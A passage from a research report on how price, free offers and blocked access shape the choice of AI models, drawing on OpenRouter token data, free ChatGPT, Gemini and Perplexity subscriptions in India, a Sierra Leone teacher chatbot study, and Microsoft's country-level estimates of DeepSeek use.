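A much larger price change took place on OpenRouter in 2026, when OpenAI offered Luna and Terra there at half price from 27 July to 14 August. From 30 July, OpenAI's general price cuts brought the total discounts to 90 percent for Luna and 60 percent for Terra. According to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, daily use of Luna rose to 13.8 times its earlier level and use of Terra to 5.6 times. Use of Sol, which had no discount at the time, rose to only 1.1 times its earlier level.

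For changes this large, the elasticity is the logarithm of the ratio of new to old use divided by the logarithm of the ratio of new to old price. That gives about −1.1 for Luna and −1.9 for Terra. Most of the increase in use again came from buyers switching between sellers. The two models' share of all tokens on OpenRouter rose by 7.1 percentage points, and about three quarters of that gain was share lost by other developers.

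Price wasn't the only factor. All three models had been released on 9 July, and firms were still trying them out. Sol's use stayed flat, which suggests that use of a new model doesn't grow automatically. But price alone is a harder explanation to accept for what happened after the half-price offer ended, when the prices of Luna and Terra doubled and their average daily use rose by another 38 percent. Perhaps customers who had tested the models during the offer were by then putting them into products. About 32 percent of the more than 100,000 customers who used Luna or Terra during the offer were still using one of them in the six days after it. They still paid less than the original price, because OpenAI's general cuts remained in force and Luna cost a fifth of what it had at launch.

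OpenRouter groups all rival developers together, so its figures don't show how many of the new customers had switched from open-weight models. Without that number, one can't tell whether the discount brought more AI use under OpenAI's safeguards.

### The puzzle of the unused savings

Despite their 90 percent discount, open-weight models won only a minority of the business on OpenRouter in 2025. In their introduction, Demirer and colleagues put the open share of tokens at consistently below 30 percent, but their chart shows it rising from about 25 percent in January to 45 percent in August, then falling back to 25 percent in December. They attribute the fall to closed models from Elon Musk's company xAI, above all Grok Code Fast 1, which was built to be fast and cheap. Its arrival caused no immediate drop in the use of other popular models, so it seems to have attracted new use more than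 it took customers from open models. Because closed models regained their share with a cheap product, the shift doesn't suggest that buyers were indifferent to price.

Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, estimated how much buyers could have saved by avoiding "dominated" closed models, meaning those for which some open model both scored higher and cost less. In the simple choice model, nobody would buy a dominated model, whatever the work is worth, but many customers did. Moving them to the better and cheaper open model would have saved $104 million to $146 million on OpenRouter in 2025, or 57 to 80 percent of what customers spent there.

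OpenRouter handles just under 1 percent of the market, so Nagle and Yue scaled up its data using three estimates of total spending, from $35.1 billion to $60.4 billion. They estimate that buyers forgo between $20.1 billion and $48.3 billion in savings a year, with a preferred figure of $24.8 billion. This assumes that customers elsewhere buy much the same mix of models as OpenRouter's app developers and start-ups. The saving is also real only if the open model does the buyer's own work as well as its benchmark scores suggest. Nagle and Yue describe the figure as the value that buyers implicitly place on things other than price and benchmark scores, so it should not all be counted as waste.

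One of those things may be quality on hard tasks. Programming made up nearly half of recent use on OpenRouter, and coding tools often work through a long series of steps. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes 20 steps without an error in 82 percent of cases, compared with 36 percent for a model that gets each step right 95 percent of the time. With qualities of 0.82 and 0.36 in place of 1.0 and 0.9, the threshold in the earlier example falls from $90 to about $20. A small gap on a benchmark can therefore justify a large gap in price for this kind of work. Customers use cheaper models for simpler work. They paid an average of $0.17 per million input tokens for translation and $0.16 for legal work, against $1.40 for search engine optimisation, so the Nairobi firm's line of business was already one of the cheaper ones.

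Trust could also affect which models firms buy. Nagle and Yue mention brand loyalty and wariness of foreign models. The two most used open model families on OpenRouter, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, are both Chinese, and an American firm may hesitate to send its documents to a Chinese model. For a Kenyan firm, American and Chinese models are both foreign, so this wariness may matter less there, though that hasn't been tested with purchase data.

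Habit is easier to see in the records. Demirer and colleagues also had data on firms buying models through Microsoft's Azure cloud. In a typical month in mid-2025, about half of these firms used a single model, and most of the others gave one model more than 90 percent of their business. Customers also tend to stay with the same developer. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its use grew almost exactly as fast as use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell, and demand for other developers' models barely changed.

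Switching costs have a similar effect. Changing models on OpenRouter is technically easy, but a firm may have to rewrite its instructions to the model and test its product again. If this costs $4 per batch, a firm already using the expensive model should stay with it whenever the work is worth more than $50, instead of $90. Aubakirova and colleagues found that about 40 percent of the customers who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 were still using it five months later, a much higher share than among those who started later. They think these customers had found the first model that could do their job and had built their systems around it.

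Nagle and Yue say they can't separate these explanations. Which one is right matters because habit and switching costs apply only to firms that already use a closed model. A firm that buys its first model in 2026 has nothing to rewrite. If many firms in developing countries are starting late, they may take up open-weight models more readily than the 2025 figures suggest.

Firms in the United States have also begun to economise. Ramp, a company that manages corporate spending, found that the average price its American customers paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March 2026 to 68 cents by September (Fortune, 2026). The most advanced models' share of use fell from about 53 to 45 percent between early August and September. OpenAI's price cuts must explain some of the drop in price, and firms that give up the most advanced models may move to small closed ones. So the puzzle may be easing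 without open-weight models gaining the most.

### Buyers in developing countries

None of these records gives an elasticity for a developing country or breaks purchases down by country. Aubakirova and colleagues come closest, grouping OpenRouter's customers by continent according to billing address. Asia's share of spending rose from about 13 percent to 31 percent in the year or so to November 2025, while North America's was below half for most of that time. But Asia includes Japan and Singapore as well as India and Bangladesh, and some firms pay through an office in another country. Language isn't a much better guide to where customers are, because English made up 83 percent of tokens and a Kenyan or Nigerian firm may well work in English.

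The records also leave out everyone who bought nothing. In the choice model, these are the firms whose work is worth less than $1.11 a batch, and they are probably more common where revenues are low. If a price cut led them to start buying, AI use would rise, but a comparison between hosts can't detect that increase. The records also leave out people who use chat apps or run models on their own machines.

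Even a good estimate of price elasticity for Nairobi could mislead. The five firms there have batches worth between $12 and $60. If the expensive model's price falls by 10 percent, from $10 to $9, the threshold for switching falls to $80 and none of them switches. The measured response is zero, although price is the only reason they use the cheap model. The expensive model's price would have to fall below $7 for the first firm to switch and below $2.20 for all five to switch. Small price changes can't reveal this sensitivity, but offering an expensive model for free might.

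## What free offers and field experiments show

In India, OpenAI, Google and the AI search company Perplexity have given away subscriptions that they normally sell. These offers went to individual users of chat apps rather than firms, and they cut prices much further than the small price changes in most purchase records. They weren't controlled experiments, because everyone eligible could take the offer at the same time. Each company already provided basic access for free, so the offers added a larger usage allowance and extra features.

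### Free subscriptions in India

In July 2025, Perplexity offered the 360 million customers of Airtel, India's second-largest mobile operator, a free year of Perplexity Pro, which normally costs about $200 (Begeek, *En Inde, le pari fou de Perplexity commence enfin à payer*, 2026). Days earlier, Google had offered every college student in India a free year of AI Pro, a plan built around its Gemini models (Rest of World).

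In August 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Go in India at 399 rupees (about $4.50) a month. Until then its cheapest paid plan had been ChatGPT Plus, at $20 a month. Go allowed ten times as many messages, images and file uploads as the free plan, according to Inc42's *Jio Moment In AI Race?*, and customers could pay through UPI, India's instant bank payment system. OpenAI then made Go free for a year to anyone in India who signed up from 4 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Giving Away Year of Free ChatGPT to Lure More India Users* (2025). Google responded by giving customers of Reliance Jio, the largest mobile operator, 18 months of AI Pro, worth 35,100 rupees (about $400) according to Bordoloi's *OpenAI, Google, Microsoft* (2025).

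At its normal price, Go costs more than twice as much per month as an average Indian user's mobile data, and Plus costs about ten times as much. Indians use an average of 21 gigabytes a month at 9.2 cents per gigabyte, or $1.93, according to the Reuters report *With freebies, OpenAI, Google vie for Indian users and training data* (Khaleej Times, 2025).

### Users and revenue during the offers

By early December 2025, ChatGPT had 73 million daily users in India, 607 percent more than a year earlier, according to the market research firm Sensor Tower. The free year of ChatGPT Go can't explain most of that rise, because it had been available for only about five weeks. Steady growth at the same annual rate, about 18 percent a month, would have brought ChatGPT to about 60 million daily users when the offer opened and to 73 million by early December without it. Downloads of AI apps in India had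 peaked in September and October, before the offer began, according to a TechCrunch report carried in Powered by AI's *India’s AI boom pushes firms to trade near-term revenue for users* (2026).

Gemini's daily users rose by 15 percent, or about 2.2 million, to 17 million in the first weeks of the Jio offer, which was open to 500 million people. Some Jio customers probably claimed the subscription but opened the app only occasionally. In November, 14 percent of Gemini's monthly users in India opened it on a given day, compared with 46 percent for ChatGPT. People who already used the free version of Gemini and upgraded wouldn't appear as new users.

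Perplexity's offer had a much clearer effect. The analytics firm Appfigures estimates that Indians downloaded its app about 11,200 times a day before the offer, nearly 223,000 times a day in the first week, and about 305,000 times a day between mid-September and mid-October. Downloads of ChatGPT and Claude stayed broadly stable, so a general rise in interest in AI can't explain the jump. Perplexity's monthly users rose from an average of 2.6 million in the first half of 2025 to 22 million in October. But Airtel also advertised the offer with notifications in its own app, and Perplexity was less well known than ChatGPT or Gemini. Some of the new users might have tried Perplexity's ordinary free version if Airtel had promoted that instead.

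The offers cost the developers some revenue. ChatGPT's in-app revenue in India fell by 33 percent in November 2025 and by another 32 percent in December, or 54 percent over the two months. Some people who would have paid evidently took the free plan. OpenAI could easily bear the loss, since India accounted for about 20 percent of the world's downloads of generative AI apps but only about 1 percent of in-app spending.

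OpenAI had closed the free year to new customers by late February 2026, but the number of users kept growing. In EconoTimes' *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT’s Largest Market by Weekly Users* (2026), Prabhjeet Singh, who runs OpenAI's Indian business, says that the number of Indian users has doubled since January. Singh gave no starting figure, so the claim is hard to check. If it is right, much of the growth came from people on the ordinary free plan or a paid one. A free basic plan may attract more users than a free year of a better plan.

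### When the free years ended

The first free years of ChatGPT Go ended on 4 November 2026, as Business Today's *Your free ChatGPT Go year may end soon* (2026) had warned. Customers who don't cancel pay 399 rupees a month, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT Go, Gemini Pro, Perplexity Pro* (2026). More free years will end over the following months, but the 18-month Gemini subscriptions won't start to expire until spring 2027.

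Some customers who tried to cancel Go were reportedly offered three months at 99 rupees a month, a quarter of the normal price. The steps Kanchwala describes for getting the offer in *ChatGPT Go India Users Get Three Months For Just ₹99* include telling OpenAI that the price is the problem and that Gemini is the alternative. OpenAI has not said whether the offer is a test, and it does not seem to have published how many people renewed. Singh described turning users into paying subscribers as a challenge for the company but did not say how many pay.

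Perplexity's free years began to expire earlier, in July 2026. Its monthly users in India fell from 22 million in October to 19 million in January and about 14 million in July. Almost all of this decline happened while the free subscriptions were still running, so those users lost interest before they had to pay. For the same reason, the 14 million who remained aren't evidence that people stay once the free period is over.

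Perplexity's average daily in-app revenue in India was 9 percent higher between 18 July and 12 August than in the previous 30 days. Some of that revenue may have come from people who forgot to cancel, because the free subscriptions renewed automatically and Sensor Tower can't distinguish those people from the ones who chose to pay. The revenue is also small. Appfigures estimates that Perplexity's Indian mobile app had net revenue of $156,000 in July, equal to one month's revenue from about 9,400 subscriptions at $200 a year. Many of the other users still had free access, so the share who eventually pay could be higher.

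### Did the offers draw people away from DeepSeek?

In 2025, Rest of World described India as one of DeepSeek's top markets, but there appear to be no public figures on how DeepSeek's use there changed after the offers began. Sensor Tower ranked ChatGPT first in January 2026 with 180 million monthly users, followed by Gemini with 118 million, Perplexity with 19 million and Meta AI with 12 million. DeepSeek's app presumably had fewer users than any of these, but that doesn't show whether it had lost users.

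The offers improved what people could get free from DeepSeek's rivals, but they didn't make those rivals cheaper than DeepSeek's app, which is also free. Switching from that app to ChatGPT also matters less for safety than switching away from downloaded weights would, because the user only exchanges one company's filters and monitoring for another's.

### Teachers in Sierra Leone

Much poorer people can use a closed model if someone else pays for it. *Could AI Leapfrog the Web?* (Björkegren, Choi and colleagues, 2025) covers 469 teachers and head teachers in Sierra Leone, where output per person was about $509 in 2021. After a training session, the teachers could message a chatbot on WhatsApp. The chatbot passed their questions to OpenAI's API with instructions to use simple language and assume a classroom with few resources. Over 17 months, the teachers sent 40,350 queries, most of them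 about facts or concepts.

Björkegren and colleagues then searched a sample of the same queries on Google's Sierra Leonean site and loaded the top results in a browser that imitated a phone. The average web page used 2,499 kilobytes of data, while the average AI answer used 0.8. At the local price of $1.01 per gigabyte, a thousand web pages cost $2.41 to load. A thousand AI answers, including the computing, would have cost $30.70 in early 2022 but cost $0.30 in 2024.

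Nearly all of the 30 cents is for computing, which the teacher doesn't pay for directly. The data for a thousand answers costs the teacher less than a tenth of a cent. At the 2024 price, answering all 40,350 queries would have cost about $12, compared with about $1,240 at the early 2022 price. For a charity or an education ministry, the price of a small closed model is no longer much of an obstacle to a service like this. Training the teachers, which took one to several hours each, probably costs more.

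The median teacher sent only about three queries a month, while the most active tenth sent more than 21. About 70 percent of the teachers used the chatbot in the first month after training, but only about 25 percent were still active in the seventeenth. These figures exclude 60 people who sent no successful query after their training day. As with Perplexity in India, price can't explain much of the decline, since the service cost users almost nothing.

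The teachers still used the chatbot more than the web. In the group that answered surveys, 53 percent used it at least once every 30 days on average, while 25 percent said they searched the web at least monthly for help with teaching. Better answers may be part of the reason. When 25 other teachers rated answers without knowing where they came from, they found inaccurate information in 10 percent of the AI answers and 31 percent of the web results.

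The study compares AI with the web and didn't vary the price between groups of teachers, so it can't show how price affects use. Björkegren and colleagues mention a similar experiment by Otis and colleagues (2024) with entrepreneurs in Kenya, but it tested access to a chatbot rather than its price. A trial could measure the effect of price by offering people the same plan at randomly assigned prices, say zero, 99 and 399 rupees, and recording which other models they used. OpenAI's 99-rupee offer could provide some of this evidence if the company assigns it at random, but only for people who were already leaving.

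### What people would pay

Few Indians bought ChatGPT subscriptions at the American price. They spent $8 million on them between 2023 and mid-2025, while Americans spent $330 million, according to Sensor Tower figures that Inc42 cites. But India had the largest share of the app's installations in June 2025. The spending figures predate ChatGPT Go, so they show how few people would pay $20 a month but are weak evidence of demand at $4.50.

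People may be willing to pay less for ChatGPT because of how they use it. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected the complete chat histories of 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Personal matters made up 55 to 64 percent of conversations in every country, and coursework was about as common as paid work. A firm can use what its customers pay to cover the price of a better model, but a student asking about an essay earns nothing from the answer. One Delhi student with a free Google plan told Rest of World, "I might pay. I'm not sure." The study's participants did paid online tasks and many were students, so office workers may use ChatGPT differently.

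Surveys add little so far. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) reports 388 responses from people in 37 countries, recruited mainly through technology forums and professional networks. Only 60 of the 165 people in the main sample who gave a usable location were in South Asia. More than 80 percent of respondents used at least two AI services, which suggests that many could easily leave one that became too expensive. DeepSeek stood out because people tended to come to it through word of mouth. The survey also included a question about a hypothetical 25 percent price rise, but this means little to people on free plans, who would still pay nothing.

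### The limits of a price of zero

Developers of closed models have used free access to reach many people who would never pay for a subscription. OpenAI reported more than 100 million weekly users in India in February 2026. Free access therefore extends the safeguards built into these services to more people, for as long as developers are willing to pay for it.

OpenAI's cost of serving free users depends on the model. Suppose a user receives 300 answers a month of 300 tokens each, or 90,000 output tokens. At late-2026 API prices, these would cost 4.5 cents with GPT-6 Luna and $3.60 with GPT-6.2 Astra, not counting input tokens. For 100 million such users, the monthly bill would be $4.5 million with Luna and $360 million with Astra. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than its prices, but the difference between the models gives it a strong reason to serve free users with small models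 or limit their use. Anees Hassan, a PhD student in Hyderabad who uses AI for three hours a day, told Reuters that the ordinary free plan was inadequate because he kept reaching its limit. When a free year ends, a user like him has to pay, ask less, or try another free app, perhaps DeepSeek's.

Advertising can cover some of the cost. In August 2026 OpenAI announced ads in India for adults on the Free and Go plans, according to Prokerala's *ChatGPT to run ads in India for users of Free, Go tiers*. Go customers see ads even though they pay 399 rupees a month, while more expensive plans remain ad-free. Some users may dislike this enough to leave, but ads also give OpenAI income from people who pay nothing, which makes a permanent free plan more likely.

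Free users may also give developers their data in exchange for access. Five analysts told Reuters that Indian users' mix of languages and dialects was valuable for training models. Users can refuse, as Hassan did, but they have to find the setting first. People with confidential work may prefer a model on their own machine even when the closed one is free.

Payment methods can exclude people from an offer that is nominally free. Business Today (2026) reported distrust after Airtel customers had to put a payment card on file for their Perplexity subscription, a condition the original offer had not disclosed. UPI makes small payments easier in India, but a developer has to arrange something similar in each new country.

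The most generous offers are also limited to India. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the free versions of Go and AI Pro were available only there, and that OpenAI charged for Go in more than 100 countries. Governments can also block free services. India's telecom regulator banned Facebook's Free Basics, which gave people free access to a small selection of websites, less than a year after its launch in 2015. The regulator banned it because it broke the principle that networks should treat all websites equally.

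These subscriptions also cover only chat apps, so they wouldn't help the Nairobi firm with the tool it sells to law offices.

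## What usage measurements show, country by country

No public source counts which AI models people use in each country. Microsoft comes closest, with estimates based on what people do on Windows computers, but these barely capture firms like the one in Nairobi, which reaches a model through its own software. Hugging Face counts downloads of model weights, and OpenRouter counts the tokens that pass through its marketplace, but their published totals give little information about where the users are.

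### How Microsoft estimates AI use

Microsoft calls its measure AI User Share. It is the estimated percentage of people aged 15 to 64 who use a generative AI product. Misra, Wang and colleagues, in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, calculate it from three quantities:

AI User Share = (share of Microsoft users who use AI) × (share of people with a computer or tablet) × (adjustment for phones)

The first quantity comes from Windows computers whose owners share usage data with Microsoft, including visits to 19 AI sites and apps such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek. Misra and colleagues leave out people with less than 90 minutes of activity in a month. They mix a country's figure with the global average when unusually few owners there share data. If owners share at half the usual rate, the global average makes up half of the estimate.

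Suppose that 40 percent of a country's Microsoft users visit AI sites and 20 percent of people have a computer. Then 8 percent of people use AI on a computer. Suppose also that the phone adjustment implies that 6 percent use it on a phone. Some people do both. The method assumes that the two habits are unrelated, so the overlap is 6 percent of 8 percent, or about 0.5 percent of people. The final estimate is 8 + 6 − 0.5 = 13.5 percent.

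The estimates are weakest where people rely on phones. The phone adjustment uses each country's split between mobile and desktop web traffic, so it assumes that people divide their AI use in the same way. In a country where most people have only a phone, the estimate depends on the habits of a minority with Windows computers. The method also assigns a computer-access value of 10 percent to the country with the fewest computers per person, whatever the real number is. Misra and colleagues set this floor to avoid unrealistically low results, but it could make AI use in the poorest countries look higher than it is.

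Many African countries don't have their own estimate. Microsoft has too little data on Ethiopia, Uganda, Tanzania, Sudan, Burundi, Eritrea, Somalia and South Sudan, so it pools them and gives each the same figure, 6.8 percent at the end of 2025. Nigeria's 9.3 percent is also a regional figure, shared with Ghana, Sierra Leone and others. Kenya has its own estimate, 8.1 percent. Data are also limited in Russia, Iran and, to some extent, China, where DeepSeek is especially popular.

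AI use is growing faster in rich countries than in poor ones. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) reports that the share of users rose from 14.1 percent in late 2025 to 15.4 percent in early 2026 in the "Global South", roughly the developing countries, and from 24.7 to 27.5 percent in the "Global North". By the second quarter the figures were 16.2 and 28.8 percent, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). But Desmarais's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* cites an OECD survey which found that young people were taking up AI faster in the Global South than in the North. A measure based on desktop computers could easily miss some of these young users.

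Misra and colleagues think the main obstacle in many poor countries is internet access. In Zambia, 12 percent of working-age people use AI, but 34 percent of those who are online do. In the 15 countries with the lowest internet access in their study, an average of 23 percent of people online use AI, compared with 20 percent elsewhere. If the price of AI were the main obstacle, people online in poor countries would probably use it less than people online elsewhere. However, Zambians who are online are probably better off than those who aren't, and the next group to get connected may care more about price.

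### DeepSeek's share by country

At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had an estimated 89 percent of the market in China, 56 percent in Belarus, 49 percent in Cuba and 43 percent in Russia, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026). Its share was about 25 percent in Iran and 23 percent in Syria, according to ClickOrlando's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026).

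The African figures are less certain. Microsoft's report shows African countries only as coloured bands on a map, and puts DeepSeek's use in Africa at two to four times the level in other regions. Press reports give percentages for individual countries, but the figures differ. *Microsoft warns that China is winning AI race outside the west* (Criddle 2026), in the Financial Times, puts DeepSeek's share at 18 percent in Ethiopia and 17 percent in Zimbabwe. Republic World (2026) puts both countries between 11 and 14 percent, along with Uganda and Niger. Both attribute their numbers to Microsoft, so DeepSeek's share in Ethiopia can only be placed between 11 and 18 percent.

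DeepSeek's large market shares are mostly in countries where few people use AI. In Belarus, 8.4 percent of working-age people used AI. If 56 percent of them used DeepSeek, then 4.7 percent of working-age people did. The same calculation gives about 1 percent for Ethiopia. This calculation assumes that "market share" means the share of AI users, which the report doesn't specify.

China's 89 percent is probably too high. The list of 19 sites and apps includes Baidu's and Alibaba's chatbots but not ByteDance's Doubao, one of the most widely used in China. If Microsoft used the same list to work out market shares, everyone who uses only Doubao is missing from the total.

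More importantly for safety, these figures cover DeepSeek's website and app, not its downloaded weights. If the Nairobi firm ran DeepSeek's model on its own server, or bought access from a host, its customers would visit the firm's site, which isn't on the list. The method also wouldn't count the teachers in Sierra Leone who used OpenAI's model through WhatsApp. A large DeepSeek share therefore doesn't indicate how many people use models without service-side safeguards.

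Microsoft also has a commercial interest, since it sells its own AI products and OpenAI's models. Its president, Brad Smith, told the Financial Times that Chinese subsidies let DeepSeek undercut American companies, and called for development banks to help pay for data centres in Africa. The estimates may still be right, but outsiders can't check them against the raw data. Bright Simons, of the IMANI think tank in Ghana, told the newspaper that there was no "scientifically rigorous way" to tell whether DeepSeek was pulling ahead in Africa.

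### What Hugging Face downloads count

Download counts cover the weights themselves. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 of the main open-weight language models on Hugging Face. By March 2026, people and machines had downloaded Chinese models 1.15 billion times, American models 723 million times and European models 163 million times. A year earlier, the Chinese total was 97 million. Alibaba's Qwen models account for 942 million downloads, about four fifths of the Chinese total and nearly twice as many as Meta's Llama.

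Hugging Face (2026) puts Chinese models at 41 percent of the past year's downloads, compared with 56 percent in Lambert and Brand's totals. Hugging Face counts every kind of model on its site, including many from individuals or groups with no clear home country. Lambert and Brand count only language models and add up downloads since late 2023.

About 75 percent of the downloads that Lambert and Brand track are of small models, with fewer than 10 billion weights. Across all models on Hugging Face, the median download in 2025 had 406 million weights, though a few very large models raised the mean to 20.8 billion. People use models with a few hundred million weights for jobs such as search, tagging and document processing, so a typical download probably doesn't replace a ChatGPT subscription.

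Small models lead in downloads partly because there are more of them. In Hugging Face's comparison of the most popular models in each size class, those with 1 to 9 billion weights have only about four times as many downloads as those with more than 100 billion. Automated downloads also inflate the lead, because Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files, whether from a person or a program. Software teams often run automatic tests each time someone changes their code, and a test may download a small model again. A team that runs 50 such tests a day can add 1,500 downloads a month without a single user. By contrast, a hosting company can download DeepSeek's largest model once and serve it to a million people.

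The larger problem for developing countries is that the national totals assign each download to the country where the model's maker is headquartered, not the user's country. Hugging Face observes that developers tend to use models from their own region, but this reveals little about usage in countries that produce few models. Even the location of a download could mislead, because the Nairobi firm might rent a machine in Europe and load the weights there.

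Derivatives are somewhat better evidence of use, since someone had to adapt the model to make one. In February 2026, 69 percent of the new derivatives that Lambert and Brand counted were based on Qwen, up from 1 percent in January 2024. Meta's share fell from a peak of 44 percent to 11 percent over roughly the same period. Hugging Face counts more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives in all. Uganda's Sunflower is one of them, but the totals don't show how many others come from developing countries. Many derivatives probably have few users, because about half of all models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 downloads, and Lambert and Brand count any derivative with more than five.

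### Token shares on OpenRouter

Token counts reflect actual use better than downloads do, because a model processes tokens only when someone runs it. Developers also rank differently on the two measures. Qwen had about seven times as many downloads as DeepSeek in early 2026, but in the year to November 2025 DeepSeek's open models processed 14.4 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, compared with 5.6 trillion for Qwen's.

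Lambert and Brand argue that download counts are useful despite their faults because other usage data show the same trends. The other data do show the same shift from American to Chinese models, but they rank the Chinese developers differently. This is probably because Qwen leads among models small enough to run on an ordinary computer, while DeepSeek leads among those with more than 250 billion weights, which most customers have to pay a host to run. Downloads are therefore a better guide to people who run models themselves, and OpenRouter's token counts are a better guide to people who use hosts.

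Published figures for Chinese models' share of OpenRouter usage range from 13 to 73 percent, mainly because they are shares of different totals. Aubakirova and colleagues measured shares of all tokens, including those of closed models. Over the year to November 2025, Chinese open-weight models averaged 13.0 percent and other open-weight models 13.7 percent. The Chinese share rose from as little as 1.2 percent in one week of late 2024 to nearly 30 percent in some weeks of 2025. By the end of the period, all open-weight models together accounted for about a third of tokens.

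The 73 percent figure comes from Lambert and Brand, who found that Chinese models had 72.7 percent of the tokens used by that month's ten most used open-weight models in January 2026. They did not count closed models. If open-weight models still had about a third of all tokens in January, 72.7 percent of that third would be about 24 percent of the platform, which fits well with what Aubakirova and colleagues found for late 2025. This conversion is rough because a list of ten models leaves out developers whose use is spread over many smaller ones.

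The same check applies to any headline that gives Chinese models half of OpenRouter's traffic. If they have 72.7 percent of open-weight tokens, they reach half of all tokens only when open-weight models handle about 69 percent of the platform's traffic, roughly twice the open-weight share in late 2025. Shares can also change quickly, so a figure from January 2026 is a poor guide to the end of the year. Xiaomi released its MiMo-V2-Flash model in December 2025, and by January it had 27.2 percent of the tokens in Lambert and Brand's data. The following summer, OpenAI cut prices and drew about 7 percent of OpenRouter's tokens to two of its closed models within weeks.

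Token shares measure how much text models process, not how many people use them. According to Aubakirova and colleagues, more than half of the use of open-weight models was for role-play and storytelling. These conversations can last for hours, so one person could use more tokens in an evening than a lawyer uses in a month of summarising contracts. The published token shares also don't distinguish between countries.

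### Price or blocked access

Only Microsoft's estimates therefore allow a comparison between countries. The table shows that, among the countries with published figures, DeepSeek's share is lower in the poorer ones, the opposite of what we would expect if price were the main reason people chose it. Output per person comes from Misra and colleagues' paper, and the other figures are for the end of 2025.

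| Country | Output per person | Working-age people who use AI | DeepSeek's share of the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | $13,817 | 8.0% | 43% |
| Belarus | $7,829 | 8.4% | 56% |
| Cuba | no figure | 6.1% | 49% |
| Iran | $4,466 | 10.7% | about 25% |
| Syria | no figure | 7.1% | about 23% |
| Ethiopia | $1,272 | 6.8% (regional) | 11–18% |
| Niger | $643 | 9.3% (regional) | 11–14% |

Microsoft's report links DeepSeek's success in Russia, Belarus, Cuba and Iran to restrictions on American services. Syria was under broad American sanctions until mid-2025. People in these countries often can't open or pay for an account with OpenAI or Anthropic, so DeepSeek has less competition there.

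The Financial Times also reports that the ten countries with the largest DeepSeek shares are China, Turkmenistan, Zimbabwe, Eritrea and every country in the table except Niger. Zimbabwe is ninth with 17 percent, so DeepSeek's share should be no higher than that in any unlisted country, provided Microsoft has enough data on it. This upper limit makes it possible to compare countries with no published figure.

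Kazakhstan is a useful comparison for Russia because its output per person, $12,919, is close to Russia's, but people there can use ChatGPT. DeepSeek's share is at most 17 percent in Kazakhstan, compared with 43 percent in Russia. Income can't explain that gap, and blocked access probably explains most of it. In Kazakhstan, 13.7 percent of working-age people use some form of AI, compared with 8.0 percent in Russia. That is what one would expect if blocking keeps many Russians from using AI at all, while others turn to DeepSeek. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because Microsoft has little data on Russia.

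Poverty alone doesn't put a country on the list. Burundi, whose output per person is $193, isn't on it, and neither are Malawi, Mozambique or Kenya. In India, DeepSeek's share in January 2026 was probably below 4 percent, judging by Sensor Tower's user counts for the four leading apps. But American companies were giving away better plans there at the time, so DeepSeek's low share may be a result of price competition rather than evidence that price doesn't matter.

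Changes in AI use after DeepSeek's breakthrough in January 2025 also suggest that access matters more. The app was free everywhere. In China, where ChatGPT isn't available, the share of people using AI rose from 8 to 20 percent within months, according to Misra and colleagues. In the United States it stayed at around 25 percent. The app seems to have brought in many new users where the main American services were missing, but few where people already had a free alternative. The size of the Chinese increase is doubtful, since Microsoft's later estimate for the second half of 2025 is only 16.3 percent.

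Some people in Russia or Iran get around the block, however, by using a virtual private network (VPN), which makes them appear to be in another country, and by borrowing or buying a foreign payment card. If the VPN costs $5 a month, free ChatGPT in effect costs $5 a month plus the trouble of setting up the VPN. Part of the apparent effect of blocking is therefore an effect of price, though OpenAI doesn't set that price and can't lower it. This may be one reason DeepSeek's share ranges from 23 to 56 percent among the restricted countries.

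Restrictions seem to make less difference among very poor countries. DeepSeek's share in Syria is only 5 to 12 percentage points higher than in Ethiopia. But Microsoft groups Africa with places where access to foreign technology is limited, so Ethiopia isn't a clean example of a country without barriers. A sign-up page that requires a foreign bank card can shut people out even if no government has blocked access.

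Phones may also give DeepSeek an advantage. ClickOrlando reports that DeepSeek's share was higher in many places where it was the default chatbot on widely sold phones from Chinese makers such as Huawei. Microsoft's report says that Huawei and DeepSeek also promoted the chatbot in Africa through partnerships and telecom services. People tend to keep whatever is already on a new phone, so being the default could raise DeepSeek's share even if every rival were equally cheap. Price may still matter if people buy a Chinese phone because it is affordable and get DeepSeek with it. Microsoft measures which AI services people use on Windows computers and assumes they use similar ones on their phones, so its method would miss much of this effect.

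A rough calculation gives an upper limit for the effect of price on DeepSeek's use in Ethiopia. Microsoft describes DeepSeek's use in North America and Europe as low, without giving a number. If its share of AI users is assumed to be 5 percent there and is between 11 and 18 percent in Ethiopia, the difference is 6 to 13 percentage points. Price can explain only part of this difference, because preinstalled apps, Huawei's marketing, payment problems and gaps in American services also contribute. Since only about 7 percent of working-age Ethiopians use AI, the whole difference amounts to less than 1 percent of the working-age population.

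Microsoft gives price a larger role, arguing in its report that DeepSeek's free service removed the need for credit cards and paid upgrades. But ChatGPT and Gemini also have free plans, so DeepSeek is cheaper mainly for people who reach the limits of those plans. It would be easier to judge how many such people there are if Microsoft had published DeepSeek's share for Kenya or Bangladesh, where incomes are low and American services work normally.

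Blocked access seems to matter more than price when people choose a chat app. Cheaper American subscriptions would bring few people in Russia or Cuba under American companies' safeguards as long as those companies can't serve them. The June 2026 suspension of two Anthropic models showed that access can disappear elsewhere too. Firms that buy tokens face much larger price differences than people choosing between free apps, so price could well matter more to them, though none of these measurements can show whether it does in Nairobi.

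## What surveys and case reports say about why developers choose a model

Purchase and usage data show which models people chose, but people have to explain why themselves. The surveys that cover reasons are global rather than specific to developing countries, and the case reports describe a handful of successful projects, several of them reported through Chinese state media. Price comes up in most of this evidence, as does the freedom to modify a model.

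### Surveys of developers

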